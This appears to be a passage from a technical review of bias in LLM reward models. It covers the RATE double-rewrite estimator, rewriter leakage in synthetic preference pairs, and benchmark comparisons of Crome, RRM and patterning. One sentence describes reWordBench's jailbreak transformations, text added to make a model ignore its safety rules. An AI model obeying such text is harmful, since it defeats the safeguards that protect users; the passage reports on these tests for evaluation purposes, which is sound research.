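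*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed style from the comparison. Ten language models judged sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no prose to recognize. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and they slightly favored other models' selections. Labeling a selection as the judge's own still raised its score, whoever had made it. The disappearance of self-preference without labels fits the idea that it ordinarily depends on a recognizable style, but it also fits the idea that earlier studies mistook quality for bias. It therefore remains uncertain how much reward models favor a rewriter related to them.

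### From the naive estimate to double rewriting

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, is a method for measuring how much an attribute changes a reward model's score in spite of leakage. Let W be 1 for responses that have the attribute and 0 for those that don't. The naive estimate is

average score where W = 1, minus average score where W = 0

The naive estimate requires no rewriting, but it includes the effects of anything else that correlates with the attribute in the dataset. If the longer responses are also more accurate, the estimate for length includes the effect of accuracy.

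The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect, which is the average change in score if each response gained the attribute and nothing else about it changed:

E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))]

Here y(1) and y(0) are the same response with and without the attribute. The dataset contains only one of the two, so a rewriter has to supply the other. Let Re(y, w) be response y rewritten so that W = w. The single-rewrite estimate compares the rewrite with the original:

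- r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, y) if the original lacks the attribute
- r(x, y) − r(x, Re(y, 0)) if the original has it

In each case only one of the two texts has passed through the rewriter, so the difference includes the leakage. RATE therefore rewrites the rewrite back again, and uses that copy in place of the original:

- r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if the original lacks the attribute
- r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)) if the original has it

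Both texts now have the rewriter's marks. Averaging the difference between their scores over all the responses gives the attribute's overall effect. Reber and colleagues also average separately over the responses that had the attribute and those that lacked it, because removing an attribute can change the score by a different amount than adding it.

Here is an example with invented scores. Suppose a warm tone is worth 0.5 points to a reward model, typos cost 1 point, and the rewriter always fixes typos. The dataset has one plain answer without typos and one warm answer with typos:

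| Original | Its score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no typos | 5.0 | Warm, 5.5 | Plain, 5.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Warm, with typos | 4.5 | Plain, 5.0 | Warm, 5.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The naive estimate is 4.5 − 5.0 = −0.5, which makes warmth look harmful. The single-rewrite estimates average zero, as if warmth had no effect. Only double rewriting gives the correct estimate of 0.5.

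If the plain answer had typos too, its single-rewrite estimate would be +1.5, and the average of the two would be correct again. The errors of single rewriting cancel when the dataset has equal numbers of responses with and without the attribute and both groups need the same amount of correction. Training pairs seldom have this balance because the rewriter usually only adds the style.

### When the leakage cancels

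Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is right on average, with an error that shrinks as the dataset grows, under two assumptions:

- The unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The rewriter is as likely to fix a typo when it adds warmth as when it removes warmth.
- The score is a sum of two parts. One depends on the attribute and on features that the rewriter never touches, and the other depends only on the unintended changes.

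The expected score is then A(1) + L for the copy with the attribute and A(0) + L for the copy without it, where L is the average contribution of the leakage. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the attribute's effect, A(1) − A(0). The paper offers the theorem as proof that the approach can work in principle, since imperfect rewrites aren't guaranteed to be able to give a correct estimate.

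The assumption about direction can easily fail, and a second rewrite can't cancel a change that occurs in only one direction. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to make the pairs they used to compare reward models with people. In their printed example for vagueness, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one is a series of points with labels such as "Data Utilization". Their reward models strongly favored structured answers, so part of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure.

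The rewriter also processes one copy once and the other twice. This difference may matter little, since *A Ship of Theseus* found a notable shift in style after the first paraphrase. RATE also partly balances it. The twice-rewritten copy matches the original on the attribute, so in a dataset split evenly between originals with and without the attribute, the errors have opposite signs in the two halves. Bharadwaj and colleagues always amplify the feature first, so the copy with less of it is always the one rewritten twice.

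If the scores don't add up in the assumed way, the estimate applies only to polished text. For example, warmth might raise a reward model's score more in a clean answer than in a sloppy one. Double rewriting would then measure only the larger increase.

Some attributes don't apply to every response. One chatbot reply contained a neutral question about whether the user wanted clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites for sentiment, the question was about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by hand and used only datasets where the attribute applied to every response.

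### Tests of double rewriting

To check the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute with a known effect. They chose whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should have almost no influence on a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. They asked GPT-4o to change only the opening, but it also fixed the typos.

One review that began with a vowel and had typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. Rewritten to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, and when that version was rewritten to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. The estimated effect of beginning with a vowel is therefore −2.0 with a single rewrite and zero with a double rewrite. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of misspelled words rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

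Reber and colleagues also tested whether length affected the scores of a sentiment classifier, which they used in place of a reward model. They resampled about 9,000 film reviews into mixes that ranged from no relation between length and sentiment to every positive review being long and every negative one short. The naive estimate changed greatly with the mix. Both rewriting estimates stayed close to zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward. In a third test, on how helpfulness affects ArmoRM's scores, the naive estimate grew as they made helpful answers more complex on average. The double-rewrite estimate was the most stable.

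With real reward models and unaltered datasets, the naive method gave much larger effect estimates than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may come mainly from naive evaluation. They also estimated that a reward model trained on the OffsetBias data had improved less on length than the naive comparison implied, and that it may have begun to penalize complexity.

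The paper reports ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers that GPT-4o rewrote for length. With single rewriting, the longer version scores higher in all eight, by 0.019 on average. With double rewriting, it scores higher in five and lower in three, and its average lead is 0.002. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how much of an apparent length effect can come from comparing people's writing with GPT-4o's.

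Length bias may still be harmful. A reward model that favors longer answers only because they tend to be cleaner or better informed will select long answers in best-of-N sampling. RATE measures how the reward model responds to one attribute, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how this relates to the behavior of a language model trained on that reward.

### Which side of a training pair has the marks

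Someone can correct a measurement that leakage has distorted, but a reward model can learn the leakage permanently. The following analysis is inferred from the design of the pairs, because neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor Srivastava and colleagues report a test that isolates the rewriter's marks.

Extend the toy model so that a response's score is a × quality + b × style + c × marks, where marks is 1 if the rewriter produced the text and 0 if it didn't. The weight c should be zero. Its direction during training depends on which response in a pair came from the rewriter:

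| Added pair | Winner | Loser | Winner's lead | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature added to the rejected response | Original | Rewrite | a − b − c | Lowers it |
| Crome, degraded answer | Original | Rewrite | a − c | Lowers it |
| Crome, upgraded answer | Rewrite | Original | a + c | Raises it |
| RRM, mismatched prompt | Original | Original | No c | None |

Bharadwaj and colleagues use the design in the first row for training. They measure bias with double rewriting, but they rewrite only one response in each training pair, and GPT-4o's version is always the rejected one. A reward model could fit all these pairs by learning to penalize GPT-4o's style, including its correct spelling, without changing how it scores jargon or vagueness.

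The results rule out the possibility that the reward models learned only to penalize GPT-4o's style. Both answers in each test pair came from GPT-4o, so a uniform penalty on its style would lower both scores equally and could not explain why the models chose jargon and vagueness much less often. For the same reason, the test can't show whether the models also learned such a penalty. The nearly unchanged RewardBench average is only weak evidence that they didn't, since a penalty on one model's style affects accuracy only when the two responses differ in that style.

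The opposite error would occur if only the winning answers came from the rewriter. Suppose a developer removes padding from chosen answers and labels the shorter versions as better than the originals. The reward model may learn to reward concision, the rewriter's phrasing, or both. Reinforcement learning could then make a language model overuse words the rewriter tends to use.

Crome's upgrades and degradations start out in equal numbers. If the leads are otherwise the same, their effects on c cancel at c = 0. The verification and filtering steps can upset this balance. For example, an ordinary reward model with a = 1 and c = 0.5 rewards the rewriter's style. It gives an upgraded answer an 82% chance of beating its original, so Crome's filter discards that pair as too easy. It gives an original only a 62% chance of beating its degraded copy, so the filter keeps that pair. The rewrite would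 then lose in most of the remaining pairs, which lowers c. This helps at first, but nothing makes c stop at zero.

Equal numbers also don't help if the rewriter leaves different marks under different instructions. A language model told to make an answer worse may leave recognizable flaws, such as oddly blunt errors or abrupt omissions. A reward model could learn to detect these flaws and still miss the mistakes that language models make when asked for a correct answer.

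Crome's ties provide another correction, because the tie label penalizes any nonzero c when a rewrite and its original are paired under an unrelated prompt. But a reward model could learn to ignore the marks only in off-topic answers, as it could with length and bullet points.

RRM avoids this problem because it creates its added pairs without a rewriter. If one model's answers win more often in the original data, these mismatched pairs weaken that pattern, as they do for length.

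### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to put both sides of the pair through the rewriter. For a style-only pair, this means turning a plain answer into a list, turning the list back into plain text, and training on the two rewritten versions. This takes one extra rewrite per pair. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o, or roughly a tenth of a cent per rewrite, so the extra rewrites for 1,000 pairs would cost little more than a dollar.

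When a pair sets a chosen answer against a restyled rejected one, the chosen answer also has to pass through the rewriter, for example by gaining the feature and then losing it again. This takes three rewrites per pair instead of one. The bigger problem is that each rewrite can remove content, and a chosen answer that loses enough of it may no longer be better, which would make the label wrong. A reward model trained only on pairs rewritten this way would also be exposed to little unpolished text, so the original pairs should stay in the data.

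One can also target c directly by pairing an original with its twice-rewritten copy and labeling them a tie. Apart from damage to the content, the two versions differ only in the rewriter's marks. Srivastava and colleagues describe a similar pair, in which the rewriter first degrades one quality of an answer and then restores it, but they report no separate result for it. Some of the rewriter's marks are real improvements, so if the original was full of typos, the tie teaches the reward model that typos don't matter.

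Using several rewriters makes it harder for a reward model to associate the label with one model's vocabulary. Results from Sun and colleagues suggest choosing rewriters from different families. Their classifier had more trouble separating four sizes of the same Qwen model, with 59.8% accuracy where chance is 25%. It could hardly tell apart texts that one model produced with different sampling settings, reaching at best 59.6% where chance is 50%, so changing the temperature adds little variety. Even different families share some habits, such as fixing typos, so each rewriter should still appear on both sides. Each additional rewriter also needs its own prompts and content checks.

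Rule-based edits don't add a model's vocabulary to the text, but they can produce only a few of the styles that matter. They can also be applied after a language model's rewrite, for example to correct the spelling and remove the Markdown in both versions. This reduces differences in polish and layout but not in word choice, which makes up much of a model's style.

A classifier can help find remaining leakage. The developer trains it to tell chosen from rejected responses without showing it the prompt, then tests it on answers to new prompts. All versions of one answer have to be in the same set, either training or test, or the classifier may recognize the answer. High accuracy means something in the responses alone predicts the label.

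A classifier that identifies the loser without the prompt may be detecting an intended difference. If every loser has extra jargon, the classifier will succeed by detecting jargon, and some factual errors are also detectable without the prompt. A more informative test uses a classifier whose only input is how often each word occurs. Word counts don't preserve an argument, but the experiment with shuffled words suggests that they could still be enough to identify a rewriter. If the classifier relies most on words like "certainly" and "overall" rather than technical terms, the pairs probably have a leakage problem. This classifier takes little compute to train, but a small set of added pairs may be too few for it to detect subtle marks.

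A classifier shows only that the rewriter leaves marks a reward model could learn. To test whether the reward model has learned them, a developer can use it to score a set of original answers and their twice-rewritten copies before and after training on the added pairs. If the copies' scores fall relative to the originals', the reward model has probably learned to penalize the rewriter's style.

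## How much do these pairs improve reward models, and what gets worse?

The most direct evidence comes from Srivastava and colleagues, who trained an ordinary reward model, an RRM and a Crome model on the roughly 60,000 preference pairs in UltraFeedback. RRM and Crome each expand these pairs to more than 200,000 examples, so they get about the same amount of training. The ordinary model uses only the original pairs and trains for less than a third as many steps, which may partly explain why it performs worse.

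### Three reward models on the same data

The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent for models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT, averaged over three training runs:

| Model type | Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Ordinary | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 | 81.22 |
| Pairwise | RRM | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 | 82.54 |
| Pairwise | Crome | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 | 87.84 |
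| Bradley-Terry | Ordinary | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 | 79.14 |
| Bradley-Terry | RRM | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 | 83.46 |
| Bradley-Terry | Crome | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 | 85.46 |

Crome's average is 5.3 points higher than RRM's for pairwise models and 2.0 points higher for Bradley-Terry models. Training noise can't explain these gaps, since the standard deviation of the average across the three runs is below 0.3 points for both methods. But the runs presumably shared one set of rewrites, so they don't show how much the scores would change with a new set.

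More than half of Crome's lead among pairwise models comes from the Safety category. Among Bradley-Terry models, the entire lead comes from Safety, and Crome averages about a point below RRM on the other three categories. Crome's Safety scores also looked the most like distillation from its oracle.

The same pattern appears on reWordBench. The pairwise models score 60.0% with ordinary training, about 64% with RRM and about 73% with Crome. The paper's tables differ by up to 0.8 points on these averages. The Bradley-Terry models score 61.5%, 65.7% and 69.8%, respectively. Crome's largest gains over RRM are on jailbreak transformations, which add text intended to make a model ignore its safety rules. For pairwise models, three of these transformations account for 5.6 points of Crome's 9.1-point average lead.

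Srivastava and colleagues also measured how far accuracy falls from RewardBench to reWordBench, its transformed version. For pairwise models, the drop is 21.8% with ordinary training, 21.5% with RRM and 19.8% with Crome. For Bradley-Terry models, it is 19.8%, 20.8% and 18.8%, in the same order. Most of Crome's advantage on reWordBench therefore comes from its higher accuracy on RewardBench, and RRM's accuracy is about as stable as the ordinary model's.

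A test of length bias uses the RewardBench items in which the correct answer is at least 20 tokens shorter than the incorrect one. The paper gives cumulative results, from which one can work out the two middle rows of this table:

| How much shorter the correct answer is | Items | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens or more (all items) | 1,105 | 65.25% | 68.60% | 83.08% |
| 20 to 49 tokens | 135 | 71.5% | 73.0% | 82.2% |
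| 50 to 99 tokens | 209 | 67.4% | 68.9% | 83.1% |
| 100 tokens or more | 761 | 63.54% | 67.74% | 83.24% |

As the length gap grows, accuracy falls by 8 points for the ordinary model and 5 for RRM, but not at all for Crome. One would expect this if Crome had removed a preference for length.

Crome's lead may instead come from better judgment of safety, if many of the 1,105 items are dangerous requests. The correct response to such a request is a refusal, which is often shorter than an answer that complies. A reward model that penalized length would also do well on this subset, so the test needs a counterpart in which the correct answer is longer.

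### Smaller gains on better data

The additional ordinary data in the earlier budget comparison raised RRM's reWordBench average only from 63.9% to 64.5%, a gain about as small as the one on RewardBench. Srivastava and colleagues also cut Crome's training data by a fifth or a third. Its RewardBench average fell by about 2 points to 86%, still 3.4 points above RRM's, and its reWordBench average stayed between 73% and 74%.

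The choice of original data matters more. Srivastava and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples from Skywork, a stronger preference dataset than UltraFeedback. Accuracy averaged across the four RewardBench categories was 85.4% for the ordinary model, 88.6% for RRM and 90.4% for Crome. An ordinary model trained on 20,000 UltraFeedback examples averaged 78.7%, so switching to Skywork raised accuracy by 6.6 points, as much as Crome did on the full UltraFeedback data.

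With Skywork as the training data, Crome's lead over RRM shrinks to 1.8 points on RewardBench and 1.9 on reWordBench. The Safety lead shrinks most, from 12.4 points to 1.2. The ordinary model trained on Skywork already scores 88.7% on Safety, so Crome's rewrites seem to have added knowledge that UltraFeedback lacked. RRM needs no rewriter and achieves about two thirds of Crome's gain over the ordinary model on Skywork.

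Crome also leads on two other base models, though these are single training runs:

| Base model | Model type | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pairwise | 78.18% | 82.04% | 83.15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bradley-Terry | 72.73% | 78.20% | 80.81% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Pairwise | 53.75% | 66.23% | 70.69% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Bradley-Terry | 65.52% | 66.95% | 72.45% |

The 17-point gain for the pairwise Gemma-2-2B model is probably misleading, because the ordinary version of that model scores barely above chance. It may have had too little training, since the ordinary Bradley-Terry model built on the same base scores 65.52%.

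He and colleagues provide a check from another group, though on a different kind of pair. They fine-tuned three existing reward models on their edited rejected responses, and fine-tuned separate copies on an equal amount of general preference data. They tested the results on RewardHackBench, whose categories include broken reasoning, sycophancy and off-topic answers:

| Reward model | Before fine-tuning | General data | Targeted pairs |
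|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 |

Training on general data alone produces 60 to 71% of the improvement. The targeted pairs add another 3.1 and 2.5 points for the two weaker models but only 0.4 for the strongest. On JudgeBench, which measures general ability to judge answers, the two weaker models score slightly higher with the targeted pairs than with general data, while the strongest scores 1.2 points lower.

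The strongest model belongs to a family trained on 26 million curated pairs, according to Wang and colleagues. Together with Crome's smaller lead on Skywork, this suggests that artificial pairs help most when the original data are weak. But part of the pattern may arise because a strong reward model has less room to improve.

### What gets worse

In the rerun, RRM lowers Safety by 2.8 points in the pairwise setting, about three times the standard error of the difference, and raises Reasoning slightly. In the original experiment by Liu and colleagues, Safety rose and Reasoning fell. The original training mixture included nearly 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, which may have counteracted the mismatched pairs that make an unsafe response the winner. UltraFeedback, a general dataset, would offer less protection. For Bradley-Terry models, RRM scores higher on Safety than the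 ordinary model, but the ordinary model's score varied widely between runs.

Crome's clearest loss to RRM is on Chat Hard with Bradley-Terry models, where it scores 3.3 points lower, or about six standard errors. With Qwen2.5-7B, Crome also trails RRM on Chat Hard, by 3.1 points for pairwise models and 1.0 for Bradley-Terry models. RRM's training data includes mismatched pairs with a winner, and Crome's doesn't. This may make RRM better at spotting answers to the wrong instruction.

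On the easier Chat category, Crome scores below the ordinary reward model for all three base models and both model types. The drops are only 0.3 to 1.5 points, but their consistency suggests they are real.

RewardBench 2 shows larger differences between domains:

| Domain | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.74% | 55.79% | 65.26% |
| Precise instruction following | 33.75% | 37.50% | 31.87% |
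| Math | 63.93% | 66.12% | 61.75% |
| Safety | 54.89% | 57.33% | 66.67% |
| Focus | 58.59% | 75.15% | 73.94% |
| Ties | 77.94% | 79.90% | 81.86% |
| Overall | 57.97% | 61.97% | 63.56% |

Crome has the best overall score but is worse than the ordinary model at mathematics and at precise instruction following, which covers exact requirements such as a length limit. An upgraded answer that adds a helpful explanation could break such a limit and still be labeled "better", which would teach the reward model to prefer the answer that breaks the limit. The evidence for a real loss in precise instruction following is weak, though. That domain has 160 prompts, so Crome is only nine prompts behind RRM and three behind the ordinary model.

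The largest loss on any single test is on a reWordBench transformation for code, where the pairwise Crome model built on Gemma-2-9B-IT scores 31.1 points below RRM. The transformation appends the incorrect program to the correct one, and the correct program to the incorrect one. The appended part never runs, so each combined program behaves like its first half. With the weaker Gemma-3 oracle, the loss is 17.7 points.

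Not every Crome model has this problem, however. According to the charts, the Bradley-Terry version is level with RRM on this transformation, and the pairwise Qwen2.5-7B version is 19.8 points ahead. The Bradley-Terry Gemma-2-9B-IT version loses 18.9 points on a different transformation, which labels lines of code "# bad". Crome models can evidently have serious weaknesses that an average hides, and these vary with the base model and with whether the reward model scores responses separately or compares them in pairs.

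On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Crome scores 74.0% and the ordinary model 74.6%, both as pairwise models and as Bradley-Terry models. RRM scores 75.2% as a pairwise model and 74.8% as a Bradley-Terry model. Crome's small drop is not necessarily bad, because if length helps predict the labels in UltraFeedback, a reward model that stops using it will lose accuracy on pairs from the same source. The drop could equally be due to noise or to preferences that Crome's rewrites failed to preserve, and overall accuracy isn't enough to tell which.

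### The effect on generated answers

Srivastava and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling with Gemma-2-9B-IT on the 2,985 RewardBench prompts. With 32 answers per prompt, GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better than the ordinary reward model's in 44.8% of comparisons, worse in 21.9%, and tied in the rest. The results against RRM were almost the same, at 45.5% and 22.0%, so by this measure RRM seems to have gained little over ordinary training.

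They also used WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark, to measure how often the selected answer complied with a harmful prompt. Selecting from 32 answers instead of 2 raised this rate with all three models, though least with Crome. It rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary model, from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome.

The two projects disagree about RRM's effect on length when the reward model supplies the preferences for DPO. Both trained Gemma-2-9B-IT and tested it on AlpacaEval 2:

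| Experiment | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RRM experiment | Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| Original RRM experiment | RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| Crome's rerun | Ordinary | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| Crome's rerun | ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
| Crome's rerun | RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| Crome's rerun | Crome | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |

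In the original experiment, RRM led to answers that were 29% shorter than with the ordinary model, but in the rerun they were 6% longer. RRM improved the length-controlled win rate by 19 points in the original experiment but only 4 in the rerun.

The DPO procedure is one likely cause. Liu and colleagues generated answers once, whereas Srivastava and colleagues repeated the process for three rounds, with a learning rate 2.5 times as high. Each round starts from the language model trained in the previous one, so a modest preference for longer answers can accumulate. If each round lengthened answers by 25%, for example, three rounds would nearly double their length. In the rerun, answers became long with every reward model except ODIN, which explicitly separates length from quality. Answer lengths with the ordinary model, RRM and Crome differ by at most 10%, while the length with RRM more than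 doubles between the two experiments. The training setup therefore seems to affect length more than the choice among these three reward models does.

The reward models' training data also differed. RRM's filter seems to have tilted Liu and colleagues' larger mixture toward shorter chosen responses, but its correction may have been weaker or absent on UltraFeedback alone. RRM's added pairs can't directly penalize a preference for length among on-topic answers, so any that remained would then have three rounds to affect the language model.

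A 6% difference could also be chance, as neither experiment gives a spread over repeated DPO runs. Longer answers can also be better, although the length-controlled measure is meant to account for this. The two experiments changed too many things at once to identify the cause, but they do show that RRM doesn't reliably shorten answers.

### A method that adds no pairs

In a method they call patterning, Wang and colleagues change how much each existing pair counts instead of writing new pairs. They first train an ordinary reward model. Then they make small random changes to its parameters and record whether the loss on each training pair rises and falls together with the losses on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard splits. They use this to estimate how giving a pair more weight would affect each split. They choose weights expected to lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, then retrain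 the reward model. About 5% of the pairs get a negative weight, and for these they swap the chosen and rejected responses.

They applied this to 74,508 Skywork pairs and a Gemma 2 9B reward model. The results are averages over five runs:

| Test | Ordinary | Patterning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | −14.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | −1.5 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | +14.2 |
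| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | −0.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | −1.4 |

The gain on Hard almost exactly matches the loss on Easy. The toy model produces this pattern when the weight on style falls and the weight on quality stays the same. Crome's content-degrading pairs are meant to also raise the weight on quality, which should help even when the two answers have the same style.

Patterning also lowered accuracy on the Easy comparisons from 96.3% to 52.2% for harmless prompts that the model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to a full answer. A more detailed target that treated each subject area separately gained 10.2 points on Hard and 1.7 overall but lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2.

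Wang and colleagues' 14.2-point gain can't be compared directly with Crome's results. They used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to test them, whereas Crome's pairs didn't come from a benchmark. The training data also differ, which could easily hide any difference between the methods. Wang and colleagues' ordinary Skywork model scores 77.4% on RewardBench 2, far above the 63.6% of the Crome model trained on UltraFeedback.

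Patterning avoids the risks of rewriting, such as losing facts or introducing the rewriter's habits of style. However, it needs a benchmark that already measures the bias, and it can use only the comparisons in the dataset. If the dataset had no pairs in which the better answer was short, reweighting could not create one, but a rewriter could.

### What the benchmarks can't establish

Srivastava and colleagues trained their own RRM models as baselines. They followed most of the published RRM training settings, but used a batch size of 256 instead of 128. Liu and colleagues had chosen those settings for a different dataset, so RRM might do better with settings chosen for UltraFeedback. Srivastava and colleagues also reconstructed reWordBench, so their scores on it aren't strictly comparable with the original ones.

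RewardBench's Reasoning category includes correct programs and faulty versions of them, which resemble Crome's training pairs of an answer and its degraded copy. Crome scores 8.5 points higher there than the ordinary pairwise model. It does slightly worse than the ordinary model in RewardBench 2's Math domain, where language models produced the wrong answers while trying to solve the problems. This could mean that Crome is better at detecting errors introduced deliberately than errors made while solving a problem, but the difference in Math is only four problems out of 183. A best-of-N test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also suggests otherwise, because Crome chose among a language model's own attempts and picked correct solutions more often than the other two reward models.

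The reWordBench transformations may also overlap with the training pairs. Srivastava and colleagues didn't explicitly train on those transformations, but Crome's rewrites sometimes change an answer's format. One of Crome's largest gains, 24.5 points, is on the transformation that swaps the formats of correct and incorrect mathematics answers. Gains on kinds of change that don't appear in the training pairs would be stronger evidence of general robustness.

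Language models judged most of the generated answers, and they may have the same biases as the reward models. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for length but not for confident phrasing or words the rewriter uses often. If a training method strengthened a bias that the judge shares, the win rate would rise even if people didn't find the answers better.

The models in Crome's comparison have 2 to 9 billion parameters. A larger model may recognize quality more easily and rely less on stylistic shortcuts, which would reduce the benefit of added pairs. But it could also learn narrow rules more easily, such as ignoring style only in off-topic answers. Wang and colleagues found that weights computed on the 9B model also reduced the bias of a 27B model. That is encouraging for reweighting, but it doesn't show that rewritten pairs would work equally well at that size.
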